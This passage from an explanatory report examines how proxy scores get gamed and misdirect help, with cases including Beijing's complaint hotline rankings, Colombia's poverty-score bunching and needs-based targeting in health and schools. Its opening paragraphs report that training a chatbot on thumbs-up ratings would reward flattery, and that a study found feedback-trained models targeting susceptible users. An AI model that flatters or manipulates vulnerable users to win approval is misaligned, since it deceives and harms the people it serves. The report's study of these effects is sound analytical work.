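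*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team's models for predicting whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the chat. The predictions agreed closely with the team's main preference model when comparing successive versions of its chatbot, but the team found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are saying thanks and good night, so training on the ratings would reward flattery. They also skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it when the final answer came, so the ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. The team now uses the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers.

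Average approval can also conceal harm to a minority. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on user feedback produced a model that targeted susceptible users when their traits were visible. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model treats everyone else well, a trial that averages over all users may show an improvement, particularly if the users it harms also give it a thumbs-up.

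## How officials and citizens change a measure that decides something

Training moves a chatbot's answers in whatever direction raises the proxy. People try to raise a score themselves once they know it will affect their careers or benefits, and this is how adversarial Goodhart usually begins. They can raise a score in three ways. Suppose a city phones residents to ask whether their street office has fixed a pothole. The city may hear the same answer whichever way the office's staff choose. They can persuade residents to say yes when the hole hasn't been fixed, which is false reporting. They can fill the hole with loose gravel that lasts until the phone call, which is a real change but a useless one. Or they can resurface the road, which is a real improvement.

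### How Beijing scores its local governments

Beijing uses answers like these to judge its officials. Until 2019, departments could easily ignore complaints to 12345, the city's non-emergency hotline. Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, describe a pothole that lasted nearly two months in 2018 while the urban management bureau, the street office and the traffic police each insisted fixing it was someone else's job. An official who stepped in voluntarily risked becoming responsible for the whole problem.

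In January 2019 the city began a reform called *Jiesu Jiban*, or "swift response to public complaints". The hotline centre now sends many complaints to one of 333 street and township offices, the lowest level of the city's administration. That office has to coordinate any other departments involved, and a failure counts against all of them. A 2021 regulation gives them seven days to deal with most general problems.

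Software helps decide who is responsible. Li and colleagues follow a complaint from June 2019 about an illegal multi-storey building in a narrow alley. The system picked out keywords such as "zoning" and "hazard" and within minutes sent the case to the street office and two district bureaus. Li and colleagues present the software as an impartial authority that officials can't argue with, but other accounts give people a larger role. *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness* (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023) reports that more than 1,400 employees sorted the complaints. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024) describes software that transcribes calls and suggests answers, while operators edit the text into work orders.

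The centre later phones a random selection of people who complained and asks each three yes-or-no questions: whether the government responded, whether it resolved the issue, and whether they are satisfied with the response. The shares who say yes are the response, resolution and satisfaction rates, and the average of the three is the government's score for the month. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"*, give the example of a township with rates of 100%, 83.2% and 80.5%, which scores 87.9.

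Every month the city ranks all 333 governments. At a meeting local leaders must attend, the city's political leader announces an honour list of the top ten and a shame roll of the bottom ten. Leaders of the bottom ten must explain their problems and how they will improve. The scores also count in officials' evaluations, and one bureau chief told Li and colleagues that a place on the shame roll was "a political failure".

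A government can score well on this measure without solving the problems people report. Suppose one office responds to every caller, resolves 40% of complaints and satisfies 90% of callers, for a score of 77. Another responds to 80%, resolves 75% and satisfies 70%, for a score of 75. The first office ranks higher although it resolves a much smaller share of complaints. Zhang and colleagues point out that this may be partly fair, since residents can appreciate an honest effort by an office that lacks the power or money to help them.

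But callers may also be responding to operators' good manners. In Sixth Tone's *When China's Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down*, a researcher who studied hotlines in two other northern Chinese cities between 2015 and 2017 reports that operators had to listen patiently and reassure people whose problems they had no power to solve. A manager at one call centre, where a private contractor had to answer at least 96% of calls, summed up its protocol as letting callers "hear you smile".

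Very lopsided scores are probably uncommon in Beijing. Wei and colleagues found correlations of nearly 0.9 between the three rates, so governments that did well on one usually did well on the others. This could be because offices that respond quickly also fix more problems, or because callers who liked the staff said yes to all three questions.

### What follows a good or bad month

Zhang and colleagues followed the 333 governments from February 2019 to December 2020. A government at the top of the ranking tended to lose about 5 points the next month, while one at the bottom tended to gain about 10. The turning point was around 150th place. The researchers concluded from interviews with dozens of local officials that a low-ranked government is likely to move staff and money to hotline complaints. After a moderate or good month, it is likely to turn to work that does more for its leaders'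 careers, such as attracting investment.

Chance could produce the same pattern. An office that would normally score 85 might score 95 because the centre happened to phone contented people, and its score would probably fall the next month even if nobody there worked any less. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues controlled for how far each government's score was from its own average. The effect of rank became smaller but did not disappear.

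Wei and colleagues used a stronger method on ten months of data from March 2019 to April 2020. They looked for a jump in the next month's score at the cutoff for each list, where governments that just made the list and those that just missed it had almost the same score and presumably similar luck. Landing on the shame roll added about 4.4 points to the next month's score. The researchers estimated this by fitting a straight line through the data for all the governments, not only those near the cutoff. Their results also suggest that most changes are temporary. Apart from any effect of the lists, a government that scored 10 points above its usual level lost about 8 of them the following month. Much of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore probably due to chance or some other short-lived influence.

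The evidence that honours make officials relax is weaker. Governments on the honour list ranked about 36 places lower the next month than their scores would predict. But this comparison included governments with a perfect 100, which could not improve. When Wei and colleagues left out those 93 perfect scores and looked at points instead of places, they found no significant effect.

The shame roll seems to raise scores, but fear of disgrace may not be the only reason. At the monthly meeting, the city's leader also directs resources to the problems that officials report, so some offices may improve because they get help. Both studies measure improvement by the score itself, so neither can show whether an office resurfaced a road or only filled a hole with gravel. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't directly measure a socially desirable outcome, and that shrewd officials may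 have found ways to raise it.

### Two readings of the rising rates

The official figures have risen sharply. The Online News Center of Beijing Forum on SRPC (2024), in an article titled *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance*, quotes the head of the city bureau in charge as saying that the resolution rate started at 53% and the satisfaction rate at 65%. By 2024 they were 96.7% and 97.0%, according to *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). The hotline handled 24.195 million requests that year. The government produced these figures, which reflect well on it, and outsiders can't check the survey behind them.

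Li and colleagues provide the most detailed case for a real improvement. They report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to under five. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share resolved through joint handling rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022. At one meeting they attended, a street office director displayed the live scores and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that his missing inspection report was lowering both their scores. Another official said this would have been unthinkable before the reform.

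In their discussion section, they also warn that the reform encourages officials to game the figures. Because the city judges them on speed and satisfaction, officials may choose a quick repair that closes the file within seven days but doesn't fix the cause. Most of the support for this warning comes from economic theory and research on other programmes. The only direct evidence is a quotation from an interview with an official, in an appendix: "Some offices just do a quick fix, get the citizen to click 'satisfied'". The official confirms that gaming happens but does not say how often.

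The same section describes heavy pressure on frontline workers, who used to put off trivial complaints when busy but no longer can. *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer) also concludes that turning residents' requests into data increases the pressure on these workers. The score makes triage harder because everyone the centre phones counts equally. An office gains as much from pleasing someone with a minor complaint as from pleasing someone with sewage in her flat, and the minor complaint usually takes less work.

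A little arithmetic shows how much gaming it would take to explain the whole rise. Let q be the share of problems that governments really solve, and a the share of unsolved problems that callers nevertheless report as solved. Then:

recorded resolution rate = q + a(1 − q)

| Unsolved problems recorded as solved (a) | Problems really solved (q), if the recorded rate is 96.7% |
|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
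| 50% | 93.4% |
| 80% | 83.5% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 93% | 53% |

If the original 53% was accurate and governments have not improved at all, callers must now be describing 93% of failures as successes. That is hard to believe, so some of the improvement is probably real. But if callers describe 80% of failures as successes, governments leave 16.5% of problems unsolved, which is far below the original 47% but five times the official 3.3%.

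The calculation also assumes that people still ask for the same kinds of help as in 2019. Calls rose by 55% in 2020, and the system accepts simple enquiries as well as complaints. If enquiries make up a growing share of the cases that count towards the rates, the rates will rise even if no office gets better at fixing roads. The answers may also change because the centre began testing a robot for the follow-up calls in 2024, and people may be more or less candid with a machine than with a person.

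One of the reported resolution rates may be unreliable. Li and colleagues say that the rate had reached 97% by the end of 2022, but the official annual report describes 96.7% in 2024 as an increase. They also say that complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline in the autumn of 2022, and that local offices couldn't resolve them. One interviewee said that the three rates "became meaningless". The 97% may leave out those complaints, or it may be wrong. If it is correct and includes them, callers were reporting problems as solved when they weren't.

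Independent evidence is scarce. Wenzhao Li of Renmin University led the 2026 study and co-wrote both studies of the monthly scores, and the city's news centre quotes him on the reform's merits. He and his co-authors are open about the system's faults but describe themselves as insiders. The 42 interviewees they list are officials, community workers and hotline staff, although they also quote a resident who was pleased with the service.

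The two readings predict different results in data that the city could collect or may already have.

| Data | If service has improved | If officials have learned to manage the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of randomly chosen closed cases, three months later | Nearly all the repairs have lasted | Many problems have returned |
| Repeat calls about the same problem at the same address | Falling | Steady or rising |
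| Confidential interviews with callers by an outside body | Close to the official rates | Well below them |
| Condition of services that people rarely call about | Steady or better | Worse, as staff move to hotline cases |

The inspections would be the most useful because they don't rely on anybody's opinion of the staff. They would also help distinguish the three ways of raising a score. If a caller said yes and the inspector found no sign of work, the answer was probably false. A patch that had already failed would suggest a useless change, and a sound road would be a real improvement.

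### Acting before anyone complains

The city of Beijing now wants to use its complaint records to find problems in advance. In an opinion article published by CGTN, China's state broadcaster, two Renmin University researchers describe this as "addressing complaints before they are raised". Since 2021 the city has picked out common problems from the previous year's calls and given each a month of special attention. The researchers count more than 70 such problems and over 500 resulting policy measures. They say the city also plans an AI agent for the hotline and an "urban sentiment index". These counts of government activity don't show whether residents were better off.

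Some of this work is probably useful. Li and colleagues describe a district that sent teams in June 2019 to inspect residents' air-conditioner drains before the summer complaints began. An official said they did it "so the hotline has fewer noise calls in July". Maintaining drains does prevent calls, but residents also call less if they believe that calling is pointless or will annoy the street office, so an official whose target is fewer calls can succeed by discouraging people. The three rates would not show this, because the centre only phones people who have complained.

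Official figures for 2024 show that complaints about heating, water, electricity and schools fell significantly, while total requests rose by 12.9%. If residents had generally given up on the hotline, the total should have fallen. But part of the rise came from tourists and ticket buyers across the country complaining about companies registered in Beijing, so the total is an imperfect guide to residents' confidence. Temperature readings from a sample of flats would be better evidence of whether the heating had improved. They would also cover people who never call, whose problems are otherwise unlikely to become one of the city's monthly topics.

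### Bunching at Colombia's poverty cut-off

When a poverty score decides who gets benefits, families have a reason to look poorer than they are, and local politicians have a reason to help them do so. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studied scores from Colombia's Sisbén registry, which uses a proxy means test. Honest scores should be spread smoothly around the cut-off, because living conditions such as floors and stoves don't change abruptly there. Sisbén's scores were smooth at first, but after local officials received the scoring formula in the late 1990s, a sharp jump appeared at the cut-off, with many more families just poor enough to qualify than just too well off.

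The timing suggests that officials did much of the manipulating. A family can hide a television from an interviewer, but it can't aim for a score just inside the limit unless it knows the weights. An official with the formula can see that a household is two points over and that recording a cement floor instead of a tiled one would take off three. Camacho and Conover also found a larger jump where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some politicians used benefits to win votes.

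The jump probably doesn't capture all the false reporting. Families who don't know the formula may hide as much as they can, which would scatter their scores well below the cut-off rather than just below it. An auditor who looked only for a cluster near the cut-off would miss them. An auditor also couldn't easily spot a family that puts off buying a refrigerator to stay eligible. Such a family reports its possessions honestly and is worse off for having delayed the purchase.

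### Scores that allow for manipulation

Governments often respond by keeping some or all of the weights secret. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also stops a rejected family from checking its score, and it fails once an official leaks the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, instead try to build a score that stays useful when everyone knows how it works.

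Their approach starts from how hard it is for people to change each feature. In a simple version, the score has one feature with weight w. Suppose that moving the feature a distance d from its honest value takes a person cd²/2 in money or effort and gains her wd points. Her best choice is d = w/c, which raises her score by w²/c. If w is 2 and c is 1, she gains 4 points. Someone who finds the change harder, with a c of 4, gains only 1.

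If everyone had the same c, everyone would gain the same number of points. The ranking would stay the same, and the agency could simply subtract the gain. The harm comes from differences between people. In the example, two equally poor applicants end up 3 points apart because one of them finds it easier to change her behaviour. The agency should therefore choose the weight w and a constant b to minimise the average of:

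[y − b − w(x + w/c)]²

where y is what the agency wants to predict. Ordinary regression leaves out w/c and so assumes that people will behave tomorrow as they did in the training data. With several features, the new method tends to move weight away from those that some people can change cheaply.

The researchers tested this in a field experiment in Kenya, using an app that recorded how people used their smartphones. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each habit was to change, and then paid them according to different scoring rules. When participants knew the rules, the ones designed to withstand manipulation predicted more accurately than the ordinary ones.

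This is encouraging, but people might try much harder for a year of cash transfers than for a payment in an experiment, and they can teach each other tricks that lower c for everyone, so an agency would need to keep measuring c. It would also lose some accuracy if few people manipulated their scores, because a feature that is easy to change may predict very well while people leave it alone.

The same reasoning applies to Beijing's score, which gives a third of its weight to whether the government responded at all. Responding is usually much cheaper than repairing, so the city could shift some of that weight to repairs that inspectors have checked. It would then also have to protect the inspectors from pressure.

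### Rewards for steps and sleep

Some insurers and employers reward people for the steps or sleep that their devices record. All three kinds of response are possible here too. Sellers in China have offered motorised cradles that rock a phone to raise its step count, so at least some people want to fake their steps. We can't tell from these products how many people do so for an insurance reward rather than to impress their friends.

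Rewards for sleep can lead people to make useless changes without being dishonest. Watches often record lying still as sleep, so a woman whose employer pays her for seven recorded hours can earn the money by spending longer in bed. She may be no better rested, and if she has insomnia, this could make it worse. The watch may record the same seven hours if she instead stops answering work emails at midnight and sleeps properly.

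Steps are safer to reward because walking itself is good for most people. Someone who paces around the kitchen at 11.50 p.m. to reach a target may care only about the voucher, but she still gets the exercise. By contrast, persuading a caller in Beijing to say that she is satisfied doesn't improve the road outside her house. An insurer can check whether its rewards are working by measuring participants' fitness or blood pressure, ideally against a similar group that gets no reward. If recorded steps double and neither measure changes, the extra steps may have come from a cradle, from people carrying their phones more often, or from walking that replaced other exercise.

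## Why the highest predicted need may not gain most from help

Suppose an agency had a score that measured need perfectly and that nobody could manipulate. Ranking people by it could still waste much of the help, because the score shows how badly off people will be without help, not how much the help would change. Let Y(0) be the harm a person will suffer without help and Y(1) the harm she will suffer with it. A need-prediction system estimates Y(0). What the help achieves is:

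benefit = Y(0) − Y(1)

Nobody ever observes how the same person fares both with and without help. If a nurse visits a patient at home, the records show how the patient did with the visits, but not how she would have done without them.

Suppose a nurse has time to visit one of three patients who have just left hospital.

| Patient | Chance of readmission without visits | Chance with visits | Benefit |
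|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Cara | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Ana has advanced heart failure, which home visits do little to slow. Ben keeps mixing up his eleven medicines, and a nurse could sort them out in an afternoon. Cara is fairly well but forgets her inhaler. Ana has the greatest need, followed by Ben and then Cara, but Ben would benefit most from a visit, followed by Cara and then Ana. Visiting Ben prevents six times as many readmissions, on average, as visiting Ana. If the nurse has time for two patients, choosing by need instead of benefit matters much less, because Ben is in the top two either way. Ana and Ben gain 35 points between them, while Ben and Cara gain 40.

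The rankings agree when help removes the same share of everybody's risk. If visits cut each patient's risk by a third, Ana's would fall by 30 points, Ben's by 20 and Cara's by about 7. Agencies that rank people by need usually assume something like this. The assumption is reasonable for food parcels, since a hungrier family benefits more from each one, but less safe for help that people need a phone, a home or some energy to use.

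### Why benefit is harder to predict

An agency can estimate the average benefit for a type of person by choosing at random who gets help and comparing the two groups. This takes far more data than estimating need. Suppose half of all patients like Ben go back to hospital. Records on 200 of them let a researcher estimate that rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. To estimate the benefit of visits, she has to split the patients into two groups of 100, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. She would need 800 patients to reduce that error to 3.5. The benefit is also likely to be much smaller than the rate, perhaps 5 points rather than 50, so an error of the same size is much larger relative to the benefit.

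*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) gives this kind of difficulty as one reason targeting by risk remains popular. Targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing people at random, but when the researchers simulated more accurate estimates of benefit, ranking by benefit produced better outcomes, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people however little they gained.

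Good estimates don't help if staff ignore them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in employment services that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to programmes. The tool recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely disregarded it.

### Intensive help for Camden's heaviest hospital users

Hospitals that use cost-prediction software to fill care-management programmes assume that the patients with the highest predicted costs will gain most. The best-known test of a similar assumption comes from Camden, New Jersey, where 37% of residents lived below the poverty line in 2017. A local organisation, the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, searched hospital records every day for "super-utilisers", people with several illnesses, and often social problems, who were repeatedly admitted to hospital.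 It chose them by fixed rules rather than with a trained model. Patients needed at least two chronic conditions, another hospital admission in the previous six months, and at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use or taking five or more medicines. Less than 0.5% of the city's population qualified, but they accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

After patients went home, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visited them, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The typical patient worked with the team for about three months, and patients received an average of 7.6 home visits. A 2011 *New Yorker* article had made the programme famous, and other cities copied it.

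Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) tested the programme in *Health Care Hotspotting* by randomly assigning 800 patients to it or to ordinary care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme's patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the others. After adjustment, the programme's readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points lower to nearly 8 points higher.

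Everyone in the study had been in hospital in the six months before enrolment, so the share admitted started at 100% and could only fall. Among the programme's patients it dropped to 62% in the six months after enrolment, and it dropped just as far among patients who got ordinary care. Without that control group, the 38-point drop would have looked like strong evidence that the programme worked. The choice of starting point could even reverse the result. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the programme's patients were 29 points *more* likely to go into hospital. The Coalition had enrolled people in the middle of a crisis, and many would have needed less hospital care later even without the programme.

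The patients in the trial had serious needs. They were very ill, and many had nowhere stable to live. But the trial suggests that this kind of help did little to keep them out of hospital. The team mostly connected people with existing services, which were often unavailable. Only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, partly because some had no phone or fixed address and doctors had few open appointments.

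Other trials of similar programmes reduced readmissions by 15% to 45% among Medicare patients, who were older and used hospitals much less than the Camden patients. That fits the idea that the neediest patients can gain less from similar help, although the programmes weren't identical. But in the Camden trial, patients with fewer earlier admissions did not benefit either. The trial was too small to detect a modest improvement, and it did not measure whether patients felt better cared for.

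*Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions in the first 30 and 90 days. If the programme caused this, ability to take part would predict benefit better than past hospital use. But people who can keep appointments may be better at staying out of hospital even without the programme. This reanalysis, published three years after the main result by a team that included Coalition staff, is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

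### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and the make-up of the school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system ranked the pupils well by risk. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

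It did less well at comparing pupils from different groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had a predicted chance of graduating of about 35%, and other pupils about 60%. A school that worked down the list would therefore help these White pupils first, although the other pupils were equally at risk.

To test whether the warnings had any effect, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12, so the warnings may have had no effect. The comparison is also weak evidence about pupils at the greatest risk, because they were far from the cut-off.

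A warning helps only if the school acts on it. Wisconsin let schools decide how to respond, and about a third of districts did not regularly look at the scores. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The Georgia students were older and in a different setting, so comparing the two results can't show which part of the Georgia programme made the difference.

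Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all their data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk by the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the school and district model. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 extra graduates, so the full model's greater accuracy makes no difference to the result.

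This argument assumes the 5 points are the same for everybody. If help instead prevents one dropout in eight, it adds 4.9 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second, and targeting by individual scores produces about a fifth more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that help may add more in the second group, because its pupils had better attendance and test scores and were closer to graduating. Nobody has measured which group gains more. Targeting by school also tends to miss struggling pupils in good districts.

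The result may not apply elsewhere. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income that a pupil's school reveals a great deal about the pupil, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers studying eviction prevention found individual targeting far better than targeting by neighbourhood.

### The poorest and those who gain most in Kenya

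Perdomo and colleagues had to assume how benefit varies from person to person, but Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) estimated it in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. They used machine learning to build proxy means tests that predict both how poor a household is and how much it would gain from the money. They wanted to know whether the "poorest of the poor" sometimes lack what they need to make full use of a transfer. For example, a family with land might buy fertiliser and earn more for years, while a family without land might only eat better for a few months.

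They concluded that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. That conclusion depends on what counts as extreme. A planner could weight each household's gain using ρ, the measure of concern about inequality that Dietrich and colleagues used in Tanzania. Suppose one household lives on $1 a day per person and would gain 10 cents a day from a transfer, while another lives on $2 and would gain 30 cents. With ρ at 1, a cent counts twice as much for the poorer household, but the richer one still comes first because its gain is three times as large. The poorer household comes first once ρ exceeds about 1.6. Better data can make the estimates of the two gains more accurate, but it can't determine what ρ should be.

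The finding is evidence against using deprivation as the only criterion, but a rule could still combine deprivation with expected gain from help. It comes from one programme in one country. In the 2022 working paper, Haushofer and colleagues warned that a planner with simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion from the same data, so an agency that copied the approach with a basic regression might pick the wrong people.

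### The claims of the worst off

Weighting gains in this way already gives the worst off some priority. It reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But the worst off can still lose whenever someone else would gain enough more, and many people think this misdescribes what a public service owes the worst off. A dying patient has a claim to a nurse's time even if the nurse could prevent more hospital admissions elsewhere. On this view, need gives a person a claim that larger benefits to other people don't cancel. The comparison of targeting strategies discussed above explicitly assumes the opposite, that policymakers care only about outcomes.

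Ranking by benefit also has a practical danger, because how much people gain depends on the help available. If Camden's programme works badly for patients without phones, a system that ranks by benefit will send its nurses to patients with phones, and nobody will have much reason to design help that works for the rest. Low benefit may result from the kind of help offered rather than the choice of recipient. The measure may also miss some benefits. Visits might relieve Ana's pain and fear without keeping her out of hospital, in which case her 5 points greatly understate what she gains.

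However, being the worst off doesn't always give someone a claim to a place in a programme. If the programme does nothing for her, giving her a place doesn't meet her need and uses up a place that could have helped someone else. Her need is then a reason to find her different help. A sensible agency would therefore test whether its help works for the people at the top of its list, and change the help if it doesn't, before moving them down.

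### Better predictions or more places

An agency that does decide to look for the worst off can find more of them by improving its predictions or by expanding its capacity. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from more capacity ÷ gain from better prediction

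Both gains are increases in the share of the worst off whom the agency reaches. It should add capacity if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better predictions, is less than this ratio. In their simplest model, need and predictions follow a joint bell curve, and R² alone describes how good the predictions are. For an agency that is looking for the neediest fifth of the population, the model gives:

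| Option | Share screened | R² | Share of the neediest fifth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% |
| Better predictions | 20% | 0.35 | 49.1% |
| More capacity | 30% | 0.25 | 57.6% |

More capacity gains 14 points, about 2.5 times the 5.5 gained from better predictions. The agency should expand capacity unless the extra screening would cost more than about 2.5 times as much as the better predictions.

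Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when an agency knows almost nothing about who is in need, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has exactly enough places for everyone in need. In the first case, moving from a lottery to predictions with an R² of just 0.01 raises the share of people in need who are reached from 20% to 24%. Most real systems are somewhere in between, where adding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction.

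They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, training a model to predict how long each would be out of work. The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. To reach three-quarters of these cases, employment offices would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk, so an office might do better to use the tree and spend the savings on caseworkers.

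The calculation treats screening somebody who turns out to be fine as harmless. That is reasonable for a meeting about job training, but not for a child-protection investigation. The calculation also counts everyone reached, whether or not they are helped. If the training doesn't work, screening 40% of jobseekers helps no more people than screening 15%.

The best way to split a budget between surveys and transfers can also depend on how a government values the results. In their 2026 paper, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash programme in Ethiopia in which surveying a household costs $13 and each transfer is $100. The programme started with data on 20% of households and paid 5% of all households. When they counted how many poor households got money, this was already a good balance, and any added budget was best split between surveys and transfers. When they gave more weight to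 poorer households (ρ = 3), much of the first added money was better spent on surveys, because it now mattered which poor households the programme found.

The second calculation assumes that $100 always does more good in a poorer household, an assumption that Haushofer and colleagues tested in Kenya. Where the poorest households gain less than slightly richer ones, a survey that records only poverty would be less useful than the simulation implies.

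## Ways to test and correct a proxy for need

The remedies for a bad proxy differ mainly in what they require. Some tests use only records an agency already holds. Measuring need directly takes visits and interviews. An agency with no better data can still limit how strongly it optimises for a doubtful score.

### Comparing proxies and finding the tipping point

An easy first check is whether a score matches other signs of the same need. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose several such checks for measures that researchers compute from text. A measure should be consistent with related measures, be distinct from irrelevant traits such as writing style, and add information that simpler measures don't provide. It should also correctly rank a few cases that experts already agree are high, low or borderline.

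All of this applies to a need score. If a council uses software to score letters asking for hardship grants, a fluent letter may score higher than a clumsy one from someone in greater need. The paper's method is to have a language model rewrite each text without the content the score is meant to measure, keeping the topic and style, and then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. The difference should depend less on how well the applicant writes.

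These checks can reveal label bias as long as the proxies don't share an error. A woman who never sees a nurse has no recorded falls, no recorded weight loss and no referral, so all three records wrongly indicate that she is fine.

The agency can also ask how wrong the proxy would have to be before a decision changed. Suppose a model predicts diagnoses, and doctors find only a share d of the illness that exists among people like a given patient. Her real risk is then her score divided by d, and she should qualify if:

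d < score ÷ cut-off

With a cut-off of 75%, a patient who scores 70% should qualify if doctors find less than 93% of cases, which is quite likely. A patient who scores 10% should qualify only if doctors find less than 13%. The agency can count how many rejections would change if d, the share of cases doctors find, were 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 for people who rarely see a doctor. That count shows whether it is worth paying to measure the true value of d.

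### Coston's test of discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a formal test of whether a model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes is predicting the wrong thing. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture something it isn't meant to capture. The test has three main steps.

First, the tester chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the real target, and a forbidden outcome that the model must not be predicting. Next, she uses part of the data to convert the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome:

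probability = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(a + b × score)]

She refits a and b for each outcome. Without this calibration, a model could seem bad at predicting the forbidden outcome only because its scores were on the wrong scale.

Finally, she compares the model's losses on other people's data. A common measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gives an outcome an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. If there is one acceptable outcome, she tests whether losses are significantly higher for the forbidden outcome than for the acceptable one. If there are several, she ranks the outcomes by loss for each person and tests whether the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would predict. A significant result is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the forbidden outcome. Any other result is inconclusive,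 since the sample may have been too small.

Coston illustrates the test with law school admissions. Her model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether an applicant's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was the forbidden outcome, because gender was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It failed when the forbidden outcome was race, coded as White or non-White, because race was the best predicted outcome for 91% of people. Coston also trained a version designed to hide race, which also failed.

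The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93% of the people in the data were White. If the scores were random numbers, then after calibration they would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and about a 50% chance of above-median grades. For every White person, the loss would be 0.07 on race and 0.69 on grades. The scores would therefore predict race better than first-year grades for about 93% of people, even though they contained no information about either.

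A better comparison is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with an outcome than to a random person without it. AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for overall grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. Coston's worry about race therefore seems justified, although the dataset was missing some records, particularly for non-White applicants.

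The ranking version can also pass an invalid model. Coston's definition requires a valid model to predict the forbidden outcome worse than every acceptable one. If the forbidden outcome always ranked third out of four, its average rank would be 3, compared with 2.5 by chance. The model would then pass even though it predicts the forbidden outcome better than one acceptable outcome. Testers can avoid this by running the single-outcome version against each acceptable outcome in turn.

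Coston says that passing the test doesn't make a model fair or ready to use. The acceptable outcomes may be poor proxies too, as she shows with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use for defendants. Police miss many crimes and arrest some groups more readily than others, so she treated re-arrest as an acceptable outcome only as an illustration. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. Her data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, so even a pass would not have applied to everyone whom courts score.

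A council could use the test on a home-care score if it suspects that the score predicts past service use. The acceptable outcome might be needing help to wash or dress a year later, and the forbidden one heavy use of council services in the previous year. If 10% of residents need such help, the council should define heavy use to cover 10% as well, which avoids the problem with the race result. People in need use services, so the score should predict past use to some extent. The council should be concerned if the score predicts past use at least as well as it predicts needing help. But if the council learns who needs help only from its own clients, its data on the acceptable outcome will have the same gaps as the score.

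### Measuring need in a random sample

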